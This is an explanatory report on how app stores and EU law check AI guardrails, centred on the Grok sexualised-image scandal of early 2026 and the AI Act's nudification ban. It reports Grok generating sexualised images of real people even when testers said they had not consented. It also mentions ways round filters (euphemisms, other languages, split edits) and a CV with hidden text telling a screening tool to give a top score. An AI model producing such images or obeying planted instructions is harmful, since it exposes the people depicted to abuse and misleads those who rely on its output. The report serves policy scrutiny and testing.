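Apple added four sentences to guideline 1.2 on 8 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company terms. They make developers responsible for removing content that breaks the guideline, the app's own terms or its community standards. If Apple finds such content, it will tell the developer to remove it and provide a plan for complying better. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes what can follow: "Based on your response, your app may be removed". A removed app stays out until the developer can demonstrate improvements. Apple can also remove an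 app immediately for egregious or repeated behaviour.

The plan is a guardrail description, and the app's place in the store may depend on it. But the new text has no criteria for a good plan and does not specify whether Apple wants test results, staffing numbers or a deadline.

Apple had worked this way for years before it wrote the rule down. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, it gave the social network Parler 24 hours to explain how it would improve its moderation. Apple told Congress that it removed the app because Parler "did not communicate a sufficient plan". By 14 April Parler had proposed changes to the app and its moderation, and Apple had agreed to reinstate it. In the meantime, people who had already downloaded Parler could still use it, and its website remained accessible from a browser.

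Apple may reverse a decision to terminate a developer who submits a good improvement plan. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which covers complaints by business users under an EU regulation, lists 42 cases. Apple upheld its original decision in 37 and reversed five. In three of the five, developers marked for termination submitted what Apple called "detailed and satisfactory improvement plans", and Apple then worked with them to make sure they kept to those plans. Its code of conduct for developers sets out a similar sequence for terminated accounts, in which Apple first approves a written plan and then confirms that the developer has made the changes. The second step is the important one, because it means Apple has checked at least once that the developer did what the plan promised.

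A developer facing termination posted such a plan, or at least its contents, on Apple's developer forum under the title *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*. The developer's AI image app had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, among other services. The developer says they have dropped Grok, moved all image generation to Google's Gemini, added a way to report content, and restructured the moderation team for "independence, accountability, and redundancy". The next update would remove custom templates, leaving only fixed ones whose prompts users cannot edit.

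Some of these promises are much easier for Apple to check than others. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the app has no box for typing prompts. The reviewer can also easily try the report button, and a test report would show whether "immediately reviewed" means within an hour or within a week. The reviewer can't tell from the app which company's model produces the pictures, and it's hard to think of anything that would disprove the claim about the restructured team. The fixed templates are probably the strongest measure on the list, and they work by removing most of what the user can ask for.

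### Google Play

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive output to the developer without leaving the app. The developer should use these reports to improve its filtering. Developers must also prevent the app from generating anything that Google's other policies restrict, such as content that exploits children, but they can choose how to do so.

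The policy covers chatbots, image generators and apps that make voice or video recordings of real people. It exempts apps whose only feature is summarising text, productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, and social media apps that host AI content but cannot create it. Google's examples of violations include non-consensual sexual deepfakes and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying", so an app can break the rules because of its purpose as well as when its guardrails fail.

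Google only recommends testing, as it does filtering. It refers developers to its own Secure AI Framework and to a red-teaming guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. It does not tell them to record their tests or submit the results, so a developer who tested 3,000 prompts and one who tested none could submit much the same material. Apple doesn't ask for test records either, except for health measurements.

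A report button is easy to check, which may be why both companies require one. It works best when the person who sees the harmful output objects to it, as when a student asks about dieting and gets a starvation plan. It helps much less with sexual deepfakes, because the person looking at the picture is usually the one who asked for it. The woman in the picture may not have the app or know that the picture exists.

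### Grok's image restrictions

The case that tested this system began in late December 2025, when users found that Grok's public account on X, the social network that xAI owned, would alter photos of real women and children to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Anyone could address the account, and the picture would appear in a public reply. People could also use Grok through a private chat inside X, a separate app, or a website.

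*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, a narrower category than child sexual abuse material.

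Musk first responded on 3 January, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This was a rule for users and did not change the product. On 9 January xAI began requiring a paid subscription to make and edit images on X, while the separate Grok app still let people generate images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

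Then on 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The restriction applied worldwide, including to paying subscribers. X added further limits in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

This description was better than most guardrail descriptions. It specified the harm, the medium and the users, and a single new bikini picture from the account would have shown that the measure had failed. But it covered only "the Grok account", the public one on X, and readers could easily mistake it for a promise about Grok in general.

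A reporter at The Verge tested the other routes with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes for free in the Grok app, in the chat inside X and on the website, which didn't require an account. The table compares these results with X's announcement and Apple's powers.

| Where people used Grok | Worldwide restriction in X's 14 January statement | Findings after the announcement | Could Apple reject it? |
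|---|---|---|---|
| Public account on X | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing | The flood of sexualised images stopped | Yes, as part of the X app |
| Private chat inside X | None | Undressed a male reporter | Yes, as part of the X app |
| Grok app | None | Undressed a male reporter | Yes |
| Grok website | None | Undressed a male reporter, with no account | No |

#### The Reuters tests

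Reuters ran the most systematic of the early tests. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In made-up scenarios, they told Grok that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and in some prompts they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse.

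*Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters report in the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

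The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the drop may be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 70–90% for the first round and 53–80% for the second, and a difference this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The reporters also chose the prompts, so neither figure estimates how often Grok complied with the public's requests. Both figures do show that a user who said outright that the subject had not consented would usually get the picture anyway.

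Reuters put identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Guardrails that could stop these requests were therefore already in wide use. Reuters didn't test harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the three also refuse those, such as edits to a user's own holiday photos.

Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. For the others, Grok gave no response, returned a generic error, or made pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. Reuters could not always work out why, so some of the 24 may have been faults rather than refusals. xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the response "Legacy Media Lies" and did not answer its question about what had changed between the rounds.

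#### Apple's rejections

Apple said little in public during these weeks. Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján had urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. They wrote in a letter that inaction "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple replied on 30 January, and its reply became public in April, when NBC News obtained it.

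The letter describes the second route to review, which starts with complaints. After hearing from users and seeing the news coverage, Apple found both apps in violation and told their developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. Apple rejected the Grok update that followed because the "changes didn't go far enough", as quoted in The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

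Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it, according to the passages in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

Apple's threat probably did some good. xAI changed the product at least twice, which it might not have done in response to a critical news story. Apple also treated the two apps separately, and so avoided assuming that a fix on X applied everywhere.

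The date of the approval is harder to explain. Apple reported it in a letter dated 30 January, and Reuters finished its second round of tests on 28 January, so Apple approved Grok before those tests, during them, or at most two days later. A reviewer who tried three requests like the reporters' on the system Reuters tested would have had roughly a 97% chance of getting at least one sexualised image.

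Perhaps no reviewer tried such requests. xAI may have tightened the app's restrictions in the last two days of the month, or Reuters may have been using the website, since its report refers only to "the Grok chatbot". Or Apple may have seen such pictures and approved the app anyway. "Substantially improved" compares the app with the earlier Grok, so it could be true of a chatbot that still complied with most of these requests. Reuters had not asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and a reviewer might have objected only to those.

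In a review, Apple could check features that were the same for every user. It could read xAI's plan, find out whether the image tool required a subscription, and see whether a plain request for a bikini picture now failed. It could not see how well the filter would work after thousands of users had spent a month rewording their requests, or what xAI would change on its servers after the approval. Only repeated tests could show that, and outsiders ran the tests that became public.

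### What later tests found

In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that had appeared on X over the previous month, though there seemed to be far fewer than in January. Grok now refused or ignored many of the public requests, including January's most notorious prompt, the plain request for a bikini. A reviewer who repeated that prompt would have seen the guardrail work, but users had found other ways to ask. None of the women in the pictures were naked and none appeared to be minors.

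"Dozens" gives no miss rate, because there is no total to compare it with. NBC's reporters could search only public posts and could not see what people made privately in the app, on the website or in the chat inside X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse images, said it did not know what Grok's users were generating because its analysts could not search behind the paywall. That paywall, one of xAI's first safeguards, also made the others harder to check from outside.

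After the report, X published a new description of its safeguards, which listed continuous monitoring of public usage, real-time analysis of attempts at evasion, frequent model updates, prompt filters and "additional safeguards". Every item could be true even if Grok kept producing the pictures. "Public usage" appears to exclude the private routes. Frequent model updates also imply that people were no longer using the version of Grok that Apple approved in January.

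X's promise had also changed. In January it described what the product would do, saying that the Grok account would not edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In April it described what users were allowed to do, saying that it prohibits them from generating "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from undressing real people with its tools. A picture of an actress in a bunny costume might well break the January promise, but it is less clearly "explicit", and X's statement that it prohibits such images would remain true however many users ignored the rule. In March, xAI had argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. The court still ordered that Grok stop generating undressing images.

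In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on the Grok website, which Apple's app review doesn't cover. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, xAI and X did not answer questions about the material but removed it soon afterwards. Most of the pictures in NBC's April report had also disappeared after its reporters asked about them. In both cases, moderation depended on journalists finding the material.

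#### Regulators

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can test a product for longer than an app reviewer and can compel the company to answer questions. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the investigation, according to a timeline from Digital Policy Alert (2026), so it could pursue Grok as part of X, but not xAI as the maker of a separate chatbot. During February and March its staff tested X, and Grok on X, from Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice*.

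Ofcom's investigation found a fault in X's age gate for pornography. Under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved the user's age could still see pornography. The gate worked under ordinary conditions, so a quick check could easily miss the fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, says that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and that X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has made no finding on whether X broke the law. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

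The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them, and X had produced three such reports. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. She argues that the reports should have covered Grok whether it was part of X or a related system. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. The European Commission announced its investigation of X on 26 January. The investigation was still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

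## EU technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the ban that turns on safeguards

The ban on nudification tools is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to write a long file about it, and in most cases the company itself will decide whether the system meets the requirements. Ordinary image generators don't need that file, but it is now illegal to sell one in the EU if it can undress people in photos and lacks adequate safeguards, whatever the company has written about it.

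"High-risk" is a legal category. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical traits). Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI can affect safety. The homework chatbot is probably outside both lists as long as it only answers questions, but it would be high-risk if it graded pupils for their school. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They aren't strictly binding but are likely to influence how regulators read the Act, according to the law firm Skadden's client note *AI Act Update* (2026).

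### What goes into the file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information to check this "in a clear and comprehensive form". That wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act in July and also lets smaller companies give the same information in a simplified form.

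Article 9 matters most for guardrails. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds, which are the closest thing to a pass mark in the high-risk rules.

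Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and puts those below 40 in a reject pile. The tool has two guardrails. A recruiter can override any rejection, and the tool stops sorting and alerts the employer if women's pass rate falls below four fifths of men's, a rule of thumb from US employment practice. The table shows the points relevant to guardrails from the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the official list of what the technical documentation must contain, with invented details for the tool.

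| Point of Annex IV | What it requires | What the screening tool's provider would write |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (2e and 3) | An assessment of the oversight the system needs, and of the technical help users need to interpret its output | Which recruiters can override a rejection, what they see next to each score, and why that is enough to spot a mistake |
| Testing (2g) | Procedures, test data and metrics, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | A signed report on the August test of the alert, with the number and mix of applications |
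| Cybersecurity (2h) | The measures in place | How the tool handles a CV with hidden text telling it to give a top score, and how it stops outsiders from changing the alert |
| Limits and unintended outcomes (3) | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, and foreseeable sources of risk, including discrimination | Lower accuracy for people with career breaks or foreign degrees, and the chance that recruiters approve the reject pile unread |
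| Risk management (5) | A detailed description of the Article 9 process | The risk of screening out older applicants, the measures against it, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Changes (2f and 6) | Relevant changes over the system's life, and any planned in advance | "On 3 March we lowered the alert from 0.80 to 0.70", with the reason and new test results |
| Monitoring after sale (9) | The system for evaluating performance in use, including a monitoring plan | How often the provider collects counts of overrides and alerts from employers, and what count starts an investigation |

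Annex IV requires much more detail than Apple's review notes. It covers versions, test data, known weaknesses and differences between groups, which is most of what a reader needs to test a claim. The dates and signatures also let an official tell whether the test of the alert came before or after the change in March, and whom to ask about it.

The sentence "the tool raises an alert when women pass at less than four fifths of the rate for men" still leaves the provider a lot of freedom in how it tests. Suppose the tool passes 30% of men and compares 100 men with 100 women at a time. If it also passes 30% of women, chance alone will set off the alert in about 15% of comparisons. If it passes only 21% of women, which is 70% of the rate for men, the alert will fail to go off in nearly 30% of comparisons. With 1,000 of each, the false alarm rate drops below 0.1% and the miss rate to about 4%,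 although a small employer might wait years for that many applicants. The sentence is equally true of both versions. Point 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, so an official should probably look there for the difference.

Similar alerts for ethnicity or disability would need sensitive personal data. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers and employers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once the bias is corrected. A provider may therefore have a good reason to limit an alert to sex and age, and readers should not assume that it covers more.

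The override is harder to test because it depends on people. Article 14 requires providers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If recruiters overturn one rejection in 200, the tool may be very accurate, or the recruiters may not be checking its decisions. The provider could find out by running a trial that hides some strong applications among the rejections and measuring what share the recruiters miss. Annex IV requires an assessment of human oversight, but a provider could write one without running such a trial.

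Annex IV is weakest on operating effectiveness. Point 9 covers the monitoring system and the plan, but not the results, so a file could be complete without showing how often anyone has used the override since launch. That evidence should be in the logs, because high-risk systems must log events automatically and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An official who wants to know how the guardrails work in practice has to ask for the logs as well as the file.

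### Who reads the file

No outsider has to read the screening tool's technical documentation before the first employer buys the tool. Under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management, examines its own documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match what the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration that the system complies.

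Nearly every use in Annex III works this way. The exception is biometrics, where some providers need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management and reads the file. It can demand more evidence, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. For the regulated products in Annex I, providers follow the existing procedure for the product, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body. The Omnibus allows those bodies to assess the AI as well if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

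Authorities get involved later, usually when they have a reason to. A market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products already on sale, can request the file, the logs and the data behind the tests. It can also get the source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through that authority. For a hiring tool, the most important reader may well be an equality body that has received a complaint from a rejected applicant.

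The Omnibus also changed which authority is responsible. If the screening company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots), the national authority supervises the tool. If the same company or corporate group made both the model and the tool, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually does. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, order the company to explain its system, and appoint outside experts. It also enforces the separate duties on model providers.

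#### Form and performance

A weakness of self-assessment is that a missing document is much easier to spot than a poor test. A provider that tests its alert on 200 tidy, made-up applications can fill in every heading as neatly as one that tests it on 20,000 real ones, and spend far less. If nobody outside the company reads the file, the provider gains nothing by testing more thoroughly. The provider also sets its own thresholds under Article 9, so it can choose ones it knows the tool will meet.

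The reply is that the file is most useful after something has gone wrong. When an applicant complains, the authority can compare the signed August report with the September logs, and the provider can't claim to have tested something else. Supplying false or misleading information in answer to an authority's request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. For decades, EU law has also relied on manufacturers' own declarations for many ordinary products. Having a notified body assess every hiring tool would be slow and expensive, and the EU is already late in setting up the assessment system it has.

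This is a fair defence of keeping files, but it only works if authorities ask for them often enough that a careless provider expects to be caught. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. The agency received a little over 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to a German guide to the nudification ban, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). That is enough staff to investigate complaints, but not to rerun the tests of every hiring and credit tool sold in Germany.

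### Missing standards and new dates

Harmonised standards are meant to make the files easier to judge. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For the screening tool, a standard could specify how many applications a bias test needs or how to report accuracy for each group.

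Only one of the standards planned for the Act had been published by October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, assigns responsibilities and keeps records. A provider could follow it fully and still compare 100 men with 100 women. Where a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail, and the official has to judge each one without an agreed benchmark.

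The lack of harmonised standards also affects who reviews the technical documentation. A provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has applied those standards or the Commission's substitute for them, so their absence pushes these systems towards a notified body for now. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems with or without standards.

The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because both the standards and the national authorities were late. The rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in Annex I products have been postponed to 2 August 2028. Guidance on the monitoring plan, with an optional template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

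Even then, older systems get a grace period. If the screening tool goes on sale in November 2027, the company can keep selling it without an Annex IV file until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The EU regulation doesn't list which changes count as significant, so it's unclear whether replacing the alert with a better one would qualify. If it would, a company that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to keep an outdated guardrail.

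### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The nudification ban came into force much more quickly. The Omnibus added two entries to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

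Providers can break the ban in two ways. One is to sell a system whose purpose is to make such material, like a website that offers a nude version of any photo a visitor uploads. The other applies to general tools, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation from a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, stresses that this is not a blanket ban on image generators.

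A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. The Act calls those who use AI systems under their own authority "deployers", but excludes purely private users, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is a matter for criminal law.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, also narrows the ban. It excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, so many of the bikini pictures of women that Grok made in January would be outside the ban, even though the scandal over them helped to bring it about. It also excludes cartoonish bodies, and edits to an existing intimate picture that don't make it more revealing, such as a change of background.

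#### "Reasonable and adequate"

Some photo editors let users type what they want changed. If an editor is built for requests like "remove the car behind us", someone will eventually type "remove her dress". That misuse is plainly foreseeable, and if the editor complies whenever someone asks, the outcome is reproducible. Typing different words isn't a technical modification. So whether the company may sell the editor in the EU depends on its safeguards.

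Recital 12 lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, runtime prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions, and abuse detection. It requires no particular one, but the measures have to be reasonable for the specific system, so they can depend on how a company releases its product. The company that makes the editor runs it on its own servers, so it can watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see what people do with it.

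To be adequate, the measures must be in line with the state of the art, and they must demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that copies the market leaders' filters meets the first requirement but may still fail the second. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get round the blocks. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later if it is not updated.

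People disagree most about what is reasonable for downloadable models. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, warned that holding developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Köver explains that the new rules take account of this, and that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system.

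That seems a sensible way to divide the blame, but the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous and outside the EU. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to also cover the misuse of open models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that showed the politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. The ban applies to AI systems, but Shultz and colleagues argue that it should also cover these gateway sites.

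Many cases will probably depend on the phrase "without significant technical modification". If a user has to retrain a downloaded model on thousands of nude pictures, the original developer has a good defence. But if the user only has to delete the line of code that switches on the filter, it's hard to call the modification significant, and a regulator could reasonably say the model never had an adequate safeguard.

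#### "Reliably prevent"

The Act sets no maximum miss rate, and its wording is inconsistent. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Suppose the photo editor receives 50,000 undressing requests a month and stops 99.9% of them. It still makes 50 nude pictures of people without their consent. Those people probably wouldn't consider the safeguard reliable, even though a company would call this a large reduction.

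The condition that the outcome be "reproducible" may help. If the 50 pictures are random slips, and the same request fails when the user tries again, nobody can count on the editor to undress anyone. If they all come from one wording that works every time, anyone who learns it can get a picture whenever they like, and the 99.9% only means that most users haven't learned it yet. The overall miss rate would be the same in both cases, but the company can tell them apart by repeating each successful request, say, twenty times.

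Under the regulation, providers should also consider people who try to get round the safeguards. So besides testing the editor with "remove her dress", the company should try euphemisms, other languages, requests spread over several edits, and any tricks circulating online.

Recital 12 says that providers of tools designed to make nude pictures with the subject's agreement should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent. A box in which the uploader ticks "I have permission" would probably not be enough, since it records the uploader's statement rather than the consent of the person shown.

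Testing a filter for child abuse material raises a legal problem, because a successful attack produces an illegal picture. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people who had legitimate authority to do what would otherwise be an offence. Recital 13 gives testing a system's compliance with the ban as an example. Because the exception depends on national law, a company may be able to run a test in one country and not in another. A provider that reports no failures in this category should say whether anyone was legally able to look for them.

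#### Correcting misuse

The last part of the test applies after launch. Once somebody observes or reports misuse, including a way round the safeguards, the provider must take adequate corrective measures. In practice, the editor's company needs a way for people to report pictures, staff who read the reports, and the ability to change the filter quickly. It should also accept reports from people who don't use the product.

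The regulation sets no deadline for the correction. Shultz and colleagues point out that new rules in the US and the UK require platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours, and that the EU has no equivalent. Removing a picture also doesn't correct the system that made it. If the editor's company deletes a reported picture but the wording that produced it still works, the next user can make another one.

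Whether a correction is reasonable again depends on how much control the developer has over the model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a known weakness for every user at once. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies already on people's computers. Recital 12 therefore takes into account how a system was released, including whether it was released as open source.

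### Why paperwork cannot satisfy the ban

The high-risk rules require a technical file, so a provider without one is in breach even if its hiring tool is excellent. The Article 5 ban depends instead on how well the safeguards work. The photo editor's company could write a perfect Annex IV file, with every measure from recital 12 in place and accurately described, but the file would be no defence if an official typed "take off her coat and everything under it" and got a nude picture nine times out of ten. A company with a very good filter doesn't break the ban by keeping messy records.

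Records still matter, because recital 12 requires measures that work "demonstrably". The useful ones are results, such as dated tests by people outside the company, trials of the same requests on competing products, and a log of when each weakness was reported and when a repeat of the attack failed. Reuters produced something like the product comparison in January, when three rival chatbots declined requests that Grok had mostly granted. A regulator could use such a comparison to show what the state of the art was.

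For now, companies have little official guidance on how much evidence is enough. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, warns the firms it supervises that the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices, which date from February 2025, do not cover the new bans. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation of "reasonable". A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

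National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. In June a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were not yet fully defined (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The final regulation makes the AI Office responsible for systems built into very large platforms and for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. For the platforms, the AI Office is to start from the risk reports they already write under the Digital Services Act. Those reports would be an unpromising start for Grok on X, since Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's first three.

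If the AI Office opens an investigation, the company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can accept and make binding. This resembles the improvement plans that Apple demands from developers, but the penalties are heavier. A company that breaks its commitments can face a fine and daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The AI Office can also reopen the case if the company's information was incomplete or misleading. If the AI Office finds a breach and orders changes, the company must then send it a description of the measures taken.

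The nudification sites that do the most direct harm may never send anyone a description of their safeguards. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still online on the first day of the ban, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU still visit these sites, and Mantzarlis reports that outsiders can't verify their safeguards. The Commission has begun with companies that are easier to reach, asking Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta on the first day of the ban what they had done to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

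## Reports on general-purpose models to the EU AI Office

Most makers of the most capable general-purpose models have promised to send the AI Office a confidential report describing their safeguards for each new model, normally by the day it goes on sale. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, but it can investigate if a report looks weak or something goes wrong.

### Which models the rules cover

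The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to almost all providers. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

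Under Article 53, a provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, training methods, data and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its test methods and results, any red-teaming, any fine-tuning to change the model's behaviour and, where relevant, how the software components fit together. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

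Annex XI barely covers runtime guardrails. A provider might mention an output filter among the software components, but the annex doesn't require the filter's miss rate. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but a voluntary code, not the article, specifies how they should describe the measures.

The developer of the homework chatbot has little to do here if it built the product on another company's model. It can ask that company for documentation, which signatories of the code should supply within 14 days. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the developer can also complain if it thinks the company has broken Articles 53 to 55.

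### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the rules on describing safeguards and applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

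The European Commission's list of signatories of the Code includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. Meta has the same legal duties as the others for any model with systemic risk, but it can show that it meets them in another way. Officials may therefore find its documents hard to compare with a signatory's.

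Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also consider other risks, and the Code's examples include public mental health and non-consensual intimate images, but a company may conclude that these are not systemic risks for its model. A thorough report on Grok could therefore leave out the image filters that mattered most in January, and a report on the model behind a chatbot could leave out the chatbot's suicide protocol.

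### From the framework to the safeguards

Suppose a company is training a model that may soon be able to break into computer networks without human help. Its first document is a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage systemic risks. The Framework must include a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would need at each level of risk, and an estimate of when one of its models will reach the next level. The company might write that it will add a classifier to block working attack code once a model can break into a small firm's network, and will offer a version without it only to vetted security firms.

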